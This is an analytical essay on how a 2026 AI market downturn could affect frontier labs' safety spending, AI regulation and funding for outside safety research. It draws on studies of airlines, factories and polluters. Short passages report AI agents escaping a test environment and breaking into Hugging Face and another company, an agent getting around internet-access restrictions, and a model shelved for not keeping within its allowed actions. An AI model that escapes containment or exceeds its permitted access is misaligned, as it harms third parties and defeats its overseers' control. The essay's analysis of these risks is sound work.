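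The lab could also move chips from safety to serving customers, but moving even the whole 5% would let it serve only about 11% more demand. It could gain far more by releasing a new model sooner.

Suppose a lab has $12 billion in cash and spends $1.5 billion a month more than it takes in, and its new model would bring in another $500 million a month after costs. Its money would last 12 months if it released the model now, or 10.5 months if it tested the model for three more months first. A funding round that took 11 months to arrange would arrive in time only if the lab skipped the extra testing. A lab with $100 billion in cash could do the testing without putting its survival at risk.

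This example is inferred from how labs finance themselves, and there is no direct evidence yet of a frontier lab acting this way in a downturn. Pressure to sell could also lead a lab to accept riskier customers or let AI agents do more without supervision. But business customers may leave a lab after a serious accident, which gives a lab that needs their money a reason to be careful.

The two pressures also create different dangers. Fewer large training runs would mean fewer new models with unknown abilities, while rushed releases would expose more people to poorly tested models. Caution about releases doesn't prevent harm during testing, though. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face and another company in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

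For some labs, both pressures would rise. A lab whose latest model had disappointed customers, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reportedly did, would need a better one to attract buyers or investors. It would want to train and release that model quickly, with less money for both, while Google could more easily wait.

A lab would probably be under the most pressure to sell its models shortly before it ran out of money. For OpenAI, that would be in 2027 and 2028 if investors stopped funding it. OpenAI would still have a capable model to release, and no other lab would yet have gained a wider lead from its departure.

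## Do firms under financial pressure spend less on safety?

No leading AI lab has yet gone bankrupt, so the best evidence on how money trouble affects safety comes from airlines, factories and chemical plants. On average, firms in these industries took less care over safety when money was short. The effect was usually modest and was weakest at large firms that regulators watched closely.

### Why safety is easy to cut

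Safety spending has an immediate cost, while any benefit comes later. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out that serious accidents are rare, so a manager can hardly show investors what a year of training or maintenance achieved. Safety measures can also slow work down. The aluminium company Alcoa, for example, limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour. Similarly, when an AI lab tests a model for three more months, the main drawback is the delay.

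Companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so they can cut it without outsiders noticing, though the consequences are sometimes obvious. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

Debt gives a company's owners another reason to take risks, as Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued in *Theory of the Firm*. Suppose a company has $110 million in cash and owes lenders $100 million. If it does nothing, the owners keep $10 million. It could instead put all the cash into a project with a 30% chance of returning $200 million and a 70% chance of returning $20 million. The project loses money on average, turning $110 million into $74 million. But the owners would have a 30% chance of keeping $100 million, an expected value of $30 million, so they gain from trying it.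 The lenders' expected repayment would fall from $100 million to $44 million.

Frontier labs have raised most of their money by selling shares, so they owe lenders relatively little. But a long compute contract works much like a debt. If OpenAI were nearly insolvent, its shareholders might want to bet the remaining cash on one rushed model, because Oracle and other suppliers would bear much of the loss if it failed.

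The public can also bear the loss when a firm causes more damage than it can pay for, a problem Shavell (1986) analyses in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because a court can't take more than the firm has. Its owners therefore take too little care, and may start a dangerous business they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage.

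The invented figures below apply this to an AI lab. Extra testing costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, so society benefits from it. Under strict liability, the lab pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it skipped the testing.

| Lab's assets | Rule | Expected cost with testing | Expected cost without testing | Cheaper choice |
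|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Strict liability | $150 million | $200 million | Test |
| $3 billion | Strict liability | $80 million | $60 million | Don't test |
| $3 billion | Negligence | $50 million | $60 million | Test |

The poorer lab tests under the negligence rule because testing frees it from all liability. Shavell finds the same in his general model, though a firm that is poor enough skips the precautions under either rule. In this example, that happens once the lab's assets fall below $2.5 billion. Insurance is unlikely to help. Most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so a firm that can't pay for the damage has little reason to buy it.

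An AI catastrophe could cost more than even Alphabet could pay, so rich labs have this problem too. A downturn worsens it mainly for smaller accidents, which a lab could have paid for before it ran short of money. Shareholders in a valuable company also have more to lose from a fall in its market value than the owners of a nearly bankrupt lab, whose shares are already worth almost nothing. An accident that halved Anthropic's market value on 4 December 2026 would have cost its shareholders about $830 billion.

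The main counterargument is that firms want to protect their reputations. Passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to avoid a dangerous airline, so a struggling one may feel that it can't risk a crash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, notes that this incentive is weaker when the airline knows more about its own safety than these groups do. Cohn and Wardlaw also consider whether a shortage of money forces managers to run a firm more efficiently, which could make it safer.

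### Airlines

Rose compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) a year earlier. She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its accident rate was 7.4% lower the following year. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

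Rose found a larger effect when comparing each airline only with itself in better and worse years, so the effect doesn't come from some airlines having managers who are better at both making profits and preventing crashes.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, though accidents were too rare for her to be sure the groups differed. The contrast was sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 1% more at large ones. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts.

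Airlines in financial distress also mishandled more luggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, according to a 2013 study by Phillips and Sertsios that Cohn and Wardlaw cite. These outcomes don't measure safety, but passengers can see them, so the result counts against the idea that struggling firms protect their reputation above all.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Madsen of Brigham Young University, found a different pattern. Airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Accidents were therefore most likely when an airline was close to its goal and a small saving might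 decide whether it got there. Madsen doubted that managers consciously traded safety for profit.

Caskey and Ozel similarly found that workplace injury rates were higher at companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that beat them comfortably or missed them, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. If the same is true of AI, a listed lab might be most tempted to spend less on safety in a fairly ordinary quarter when it was about to narrowly miss a forecast.

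### Factories and chemical plants

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of the fall in injuries after a government inspection that ends in a penalty.

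Companies with more debt may also differ in other ways that affect injuries, such as using heavier machinery. The researchers therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a tax holiday on foreign profits in 2004, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. In all three, injuries tended to fall when companies gained cash and rise when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow cuts injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. Each event has weaknesses as a test, but the three affected largely different companies, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all the results.

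An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. The study was small and counted violations rather than injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that a company short of money may cut spending in ways that inspectors don't penalise. An AI lab could do the same by running every test it had publicly promised but giving staff less time to investigate odd results.

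Pollution is a closer comparison to AI than workplace injuries are, because most of the harm falls on people who neither work for the company nor buy from it. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied how toxic releases by listed American companies changed when money became easier to get. They used the 2004 tax holiday, increases in the value of companies' property that made borrowing easier, and flows of money into mutual funds that temporarily raised share prices. Toxic releases fell by 8% to 18% when money became easier to get. Companies that were short of money spent 14% less on reducing pollution.

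The cuts depended on how closely regulators were watching, and Xu and Kim conclude that companies choose when and where to pollute. Regulators were stricter in areas where air quality already failed national standards, and companies moved money there from places with looser rules. Small polluters, which get less attention from regulators, responded much more to a shortage of money than large ones did.

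### What lenders prevent

Lenders have a strong incentive to stop a struggling company from taking large risks with their money, and they often succeed. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, examined 184 oil and gas companies, which choose between exploring for new reserves and drilling in known ones. About 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of wells in known reserves, so the share of investment spent on exploration is a good measure of the financial risk a company took.

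Companies with heavy debts explored less, whereas Jensen and Meckling's argument implies that they should have explored more. In years when a company's debt was in the highest quarter of the sample, the share of its investment spent on exploration was about 22% lower than average. Companies also became more cautious after the oil price collapses of 1998 and 2008 made their debts larger relative to their assets. The change was greatest at companies with bank loans, debts due soon, and strict covenants, which are conditions that give a lender more power if the borrower's finances worsen.

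Other companies do take more risks under financial pressure. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied industrial companies hit by hurricanes. Companies in moderate distress moved money into risky, low-value businesses, but those in severe distress didn't, because they had broken their loan covenants and their lenders had taken more control.

But what lenders do to protect their loans doesn't always protect other people. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety for ordinary employees got worse after companies broke covenants, because creditors pushed them to cut costs. This is compatible with Gilje's result, because he measured only financial risk, such as drilling a dry well, and not the risk that a badly maintained well kills someone.

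A lab under its lenders' control might therefore both cancel a speculative training run and lay off safety researchers. Investor-financed labs have had few lenders with this kind of power, though Anthropic may acquire some if it borrows to pay for its compute contracts. Such lenders would probably make Anthropic less likely to risk all its money on one very large model, but they would have no particular reason to want more testing.

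### The team cuts of 2022 and 2023

The technology downturn of 2022 and 2023 is the nearest thing to a test of this in AI. Several large companies cut or broke up teams that worked on the ethics of AI and other new products:

- In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products.
- In November 2022 Twitter laid off almost all of a small team that studied bias in its algorithms.
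- In early 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, according to the newsletter Platformer.
- In March 2023 Twitch, a video-streaming site that Amazon owns, disbanded its ethical AI team and made each product team responsible for avoiding bias.

Some employees found other jobs in the same companies, and Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. Still, Microsoft was cutting less than 5% of its workforce when it closed the whole ethics and society team, so an even cut across the company doesn't explain the closure.

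A shortage of money doesn't explain it well either. Microsoft was extremely profitable and announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI that same winter. Platformer reported that an executive had told the team about strong pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft seems to have wanted to spend less on reviewing products and more on releasing them, and the layoffs gave it an opportunity to do so.

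Twitter fits the research on debt better. Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022 left the company with about $13 billion of new debt, and he laid off roughly half its staff within days. But he disagreed with much of what the previous managers had done, so he might have closed the team even without the debt.

Companies have cut safety teams in good years too. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after its quarterly profit had more than doubled. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a new team, Superalignment, that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when investors were competing to fund the company.

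OpenAI was also careful when money was scarce. It finished training GPT-4 during the bear market and says it then spent six months making the model safer. But it had Microsoft's money by the release in March 2023, and it had no strong competitor before ChatGPT came out, so it was under less pressure than a lab would be today.

These team closures are weak evidence that a downturn makes labs less safe, because most of the teams worked on fairness and harmful content rather than catastrophic risks, and most of the companies weren't short of money. The closures are better evidence that executives consider such teams optional. If executives cut them at profitable companies, they would probably be at least as willing to cut them at a company with a year of cash left.

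### Pauses and releases in 2026

The labs showed unusual restraint in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused most other work with its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably keep to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

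All these decisions came before the Nasdaq's record high on 6 October, so the labs made them while money was easy to raise. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or almost $1 billion a week. A pause that left a tenth of that compute idle would waste nearly $100 million a week, a small sum for a company that had just raised $122 billion. The pauses show that a rich lab will sometimes slow down after a frightening accident, but a lab short of money might not.

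Plentiful funding didn't guarantee caution, though. Anthropic raised $95 billion in the first half of 2026, but that February it dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This makes its caution depend on its lead, much as in the race models, whether or not there is a downturn.

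Investors reacted only briefly to the calls for restraint. AI and chip shares fell around the world after Amodei's appeal on 12 September, and Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, warned that a rethink of AI spending would affect the whole economy. But chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network, helped by the success of Meta's new assistant, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in mid-September that the company delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, so a delay evidently need not ruin a product.

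During the September fall, investors moved money from chipmakers into software and large technology companies. They seem to have feared lower chip sales more than they objected to safety. The reaction is also weak evidence of how investors would treat a lab that slowed down alone, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time. Two months later, investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked for its shares, even though its chief executive had called for slower development.

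OpenAI's revenue shortfall in the autumn could discourage restraint even if restraint did not cause it. The *Journal* blamed much of the shortfall on GPT-6.2's weak debut, as NDTV Profit notes, and not on the pauses. The pauses may have contributed, because an unreleased model earns nothing and the delays might have affected later work. But there is no good evidence that they did, and GPT-6.2 could have disappointed customers for many other reasons. Investors who see a company shelve a model and then miss its revenue target may still connect the two.

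By the end of November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2, at most two months after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It might have fixed the earlier model's faults, released a weaker model that was easier to control, or accepted more risk because it needed the revenue. GPT-6.2's poor reception fits the weaker-model explanation slightly better than the others. The timing alone doesn't show that the sell-off made OpenAI less careful, especially since it still had enough money to last until 2028.

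It is too early to expect much change in safety staffing. In the last downturn, the Nasdaq peaked in November 2021. Meta disbanded its first team ten months later, and Microsoft closed a team more than a year after the peak. If companies reacted at the same speed this time, the cuts would come between August 2027 and early 2028. Outsiders might not notice them at first, because labs don't regularly publish how many people work on safety.

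The labs' promises may be easier to check. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would cost little compared with a training run, but they could delay a release that a lab badly needed. If either lab limited the evaluators' access in 2027 as its finances worsened, that would be better evidence of financial pressure than a smaller safety team.

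### Which labs would cut safety first?

Anthropic now has to report its results every quarter, and analysts will publish forecasts of them. If Caskey and Ozel's findings apply, Anthropic will be under the most pressure when it is just short of a forecast. Releasing a model in the last week of March instead of in April could be enough to meet the forecast. But Anthropic has plenty of cash, and its shareholders would lose a great deal if a serious accident hurt the share price.

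OpenAI has no published quarterly forecasts to meet. Altman told *Fortune* that the company felt no pressure to list its shares, but he would probably have said so either way. The pressure is greatest when OpenAI needs another funding round, because investors can then make faster growth a condition. As the money from March runs down, OpenAI will also have less to lose from an accident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Their directors can therefore put safety first, but they would still have to find the money for it.

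Google DeepMind most resembles Rose's large airlines. Its owner, Alphabet, is rich, and an accident could damage Alphabet's advertising and cloud businesses as well as its AI products. Google DeepMind is therefore the least likely of the three to cut safety work for lack of cash. But Alphabet could still cut it for other reasons, as Microsoft did in 2023, such as to catch up with a rival. xAI's owner, SpaceX, is also large, but it is spending more than it earns, so it offers less protection.

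Rose suggests that large airlines may have stayed safe when profits fell because they could raise money more easily or because federal inspectors watched them more closely. Frontier labs have also been able to raise money easily, but they haven't faced inspection as strict. If inspection kept large airlines safe, large labs may behave more like small airlines.

The size of the effects may not carry over to AI labs either. Changes of 7% in accidents and 14% in toxic releases are moderate, but they came from ordinary swings in the finances of established companies. A lab whose funding stopped would face a much larger shock. Engineers also know how to maintain planes and filter chimney smoke, so spending more on this work reliably reduces the danger, but nobody knows how much safer another $100 million would make a frontier model.

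Some safety work also makes an AI model more useful, whereas pollution control seldom improves a company's product. Business customers want an agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a lab that needs revenue has good reason to keep paying for the work that makes agents reliable. Customers have much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. A lab short of money could easily cut these tests while its products appeared to become more reliable.

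## What does a downturn do to AI regulation and to money for safety research?

A lab that is short of money may drop safety tests that its customers don't pay for. Governments could require those tests, but people who study the question disagree about whether a downturn would make strict regulation easier or harder. Researchers outside the labs could do some of the work, but a downturn would probably reduce their funding, because much of it comes from people who own technology shares.

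### A chance to pass stricter rules

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025), who wants tighter restrictions on AI companies, argues that a crash would help regulation. Remmelt expects that the labs would be short of money and their executives too distracted to resist coordinated campaigns. Journalists would turn on companies they used to admire, and the public would be angry about the wasted money as well as the harm AI had done. Campaigners could then win reforms that lobbyists couldn't easily undo. Remmelt doesn't say how long the opportunity would last, but it would presumably shrink as the companies recovered.

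Remmelt thinks the alternative, waiting for a frightening accident, is a worse plan. Nobody knows when one will happen, and an accident serious enough to change people's minds might mean that AI was already very powerful. The industry could also use it to raise money for supposedly safer systems.

The argument is weakest on lobbying, because political spending costs far less than compute. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 midterm elections, a record for one donor, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute every three and a half days. A lab could therefore lose most of its funding and still afford to lobby. Money doesn't guarantee success either. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly all of November's votes on data centres, even though Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that they outspent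 local opponents by about 100 to 1.

### Ridicule, jobs and investment

The writer Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a crash could instead make new policies harder to pass for some years. People who had called AI dangerous would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and the issue would lose its urgency. Todd didn't think this reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when AI would transform the world, which is too little to make the subject unimportant.

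Remmelt also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, but thinks other complaints could still lead to binding rules if civic groups that usually oppose each other worked together. Remmelt doubts that AI safety researchers are the right people to organise this. But a coalition united by anger over electricity bills and lost savings might get rules on only those issues, with no change to how frontier models are tested.

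The dot-com bust gives both of them some support. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a strict law on company accounts, almost unanimously in July 2002, a month after WorldCom admitted its fraud. So a bust can produce binding rules quickly, but this law dealt with the wrongdoing the bust had exposed and did little about the internet itself.

A third possibility is that governments relax rules to protect jobs and investment. Congress tightened financial regulation in 2010, after the banking crisis, but in 2012, with unemployment still above 8%, it passed the JOBS Act, which made it easier for young companies to sell shares. The AI industry already makes an economic case for looser rules. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because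 faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, but a government with falling tax revenue might still find the argument tempting.

### Opposition that came before the fall

The November 2026 elections are an imperfect test of these predictions, because the regulatory argument assumes that the market falls first, and the elections helped to cause the fall. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when AI shares plunged on 5 November, two days after the vote, economic news was fairly good and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell. So neither a recession scare nor rising interest rates explains the drop well. Fear of limits on data centres is a better explanation for that day, though AI shares had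 already been falling for a month.

Public opposition to data centres was strong before any downturn. In an August survey, 75% of Americans opposed them in their own communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The AI industry had also lost political fights during the boom. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

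In November voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other trackers counted a few more. Many of the measures were narrow. Some applied only to sites that used more than 25 megawatts, and others lasted only 180 days. A Kansas measure went much further and banned for ten years any centre that used more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

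So far, local bans have had little effect on construction. More than 300 bans have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that developers expected to bring into use by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so the bans will mostly affect later projects. They may also help companies that already own data centres, since fewer new sites would compete for tenants.

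The new limits could slow the growth of compute without making any model safer. But AI policy also mattered to voters in national races. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about their electricity bills and how many about dangerous models.

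### The new Congress and the president

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 want different things. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer put electricity costs first. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*, Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would require independent experts to test leading models, as well as clearer rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the committee that handles technology, wants enforceable safety standards and audits before release.

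President Trump has shown no sign of agreeing. In September, his vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Three days after the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and would help states that wanted to get rich from it (Hindustan Times, *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*). He also blamed the Democrats for the fall in share prices.

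The Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the party must win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

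Some bills might get that much support. On 9 November, four days after the market fell, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with power. The vote was only procedural, but it suggests that a law on electricity costs is much closer than a law on frontier models.

The leading House bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers of the largest models. The first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in those areas. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The sell-off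 was under way by then and had evidently not made her more lenient toward developers.

Congress can also investigate companies without the president's approval. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. For now this is only a request, but starting in January, committees can demand documents and make executives testify. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

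States may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate halt to new data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Texas is one of the main places companies want to build, so her decision could matter more than dozens of local votes.

A month of statements can't show how these politicians would behave in a long slump. By early December, few people had lost their jobs because of the sell-off, and the new Congress had not yet met. If AI companies began to close data centres in 2028, the same voters might care more about local jobs than about electricity bills. Binding rules on frontier models seem most likely if a downturn coincides with a scandal or accident at a lab, because people would then have a reason to regulate the models as well as the data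 centres.

### Why donors lose money at the same time

Safety researchers outside the labs work mainly at universities and nonprofit organisations. Many depend on a few rich donors who made their money in technology. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another major donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. He and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic.

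A fall in technology shares therefore reduces several donors' wealth at once, and their other investments may not protect them. Todd pointed out that an AI crash would probably come when other shares and cryptocurrencies were also falling. In 2024 he calculated from the prices of share options that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year, which is a high risk for a charity that has promised three years of grants.

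Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donors can fund more safety research when it is most urgent. They have less money if AI stalls, but also more time. The strategy works best when share prices follow technical progress. In a financial bust, the shares could fall by half while models kept improving, leaving donors with less money for research that was still needed.

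Critics of mission hedging also object that a donor who owns AI shares loses money if governments restrict AI, and so may be reluctant to fund campaigns for restrictions. Selling the shares would remove this conflict of interest, but the donor would miss out on large returns if AI companies come to dominate the stock market.

### The collapse of FTX

Safety research has suddenly lost a major donor before. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, started the Future Fund to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million in grants and investments.

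FTX ran out of money in early November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other jobs because they were counting on the money.

Even grantees who had already been paid could lose the money, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return recent payments. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under human control, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to repay about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

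Open Philanthropy offered to consider applications from people who had lost grants, but paused most new commitments of this kind for a time and then became more selective. It could not easily replace all the missing money because Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. The two largest donors both lost money that year, although they had made their fortunes in different industries.

FTX also owned about 8% of Anthropic, a stake it had bought for $500 million in April 2022. The people managing its bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers and other creditors. Even if later share sales had halved the stake to 4%, it would have been worth about $60 billion at Anthropic's listing price. None of that would necessarily have gone to charity, because FTX had bought the stake partly with its customers' money.

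An ordinary fall in share prices would do less damage than FTX's collapse did. The fraud that sent Bankman-Fried to prison is why grantees had to worry about returning money they had already spent. A donor whose shares halve in value can still pay existing grants and make fewer new ones. But a grant that depends on shares the donor hasn't sold can disappear with or without fraud.

### Fortunes in Anthropic shares

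Expected giving now depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge was worth about $100 billion at the share price low of 25 November and about $170 billion at the close on 4 December. That difference of about $70 billion is almost nine times the roughly $8 billion Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

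Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. About 20% of its shares are meant for the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported for its listing, that 20% would be worth about $300 billion.

Little of this is cash yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so their donations depend on the share price then. Some insiders could sell earlier. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after trading began, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

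AI safety will get only part of the total. Charities for global health and animal welfare also expect large gifts, and Anthropic's fund may give money directly to people whose jobs AI affects. If 5% of the co-founders' $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $560 million a year. After a 90% fall in the share price, it would still be $56 million a year, compared with the roughly $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered for technical safety research in its early 2025 call for proposals.

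So a crash might mostly keep safety funding from growing, without cutting it below its 2025 level. The danger is greater for organisations that expand before the money arrives. Because it expects more donations, Coefficient Giving has already raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion. An AI safety group that doubled its staff on the same expectation could lose funding it had counted on, as FTX's grantees did.

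### Could governments fill the gap?

Governments could fairly easily replace much of the present funding for safety research outside the labs, because that research costs little compared with building AI. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute started a £15 million fund for outside researchers. These budgets don't depend on Anthropic's share price, though they could shrink if a recession cut tax revenue.

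Changing political priorities are probably a larger risk to government funding for safety research than falling tax revenue. Remmelt complained in 2025 that the United States was dismantling its AI safety institute and that Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. Government institutes tend to favour work that officials can use soon, such as tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. They are unlikely to pay for research that criticises government policy or for campaigns to pause AI. That work would still need private donors, a few of whom have money that no longer depends on AI shares. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021 and sold much of it.

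### Less money or more time?

Whether safety research gains or loses depends mainly on how long the downturn lasts. In the earlier example of flat spending on chips, AI took 24 months to become able to do month-long tasks, compared with 13.5 months if spending kept growing. If research output fell in proportion to funding, safety researchers could lose up to 44% of their funding and still get as much done before AI reached that point. They might be able to lose even more, because funders would probably drop the least promising projects first.

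The extra time would therefore probably be worth more than the lost money in a downturn of several years, but in a short one the loss could easily matter more. Donors can cut grants within weeks, while chips that companies have already ordered may keep compute growing for a year or two. During that period, safety researchers would have less money and AI would advance almost as fast as before. A research group that closed in the first year might not be there to use the extra time later.

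The value of that time also depends on the kind of research. Researchers can spend years using existing models to study the mathematics of how AI systems learn. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in models that nobody has built yet, and delaying those models doesn't let researchers study the abilities any sooner.
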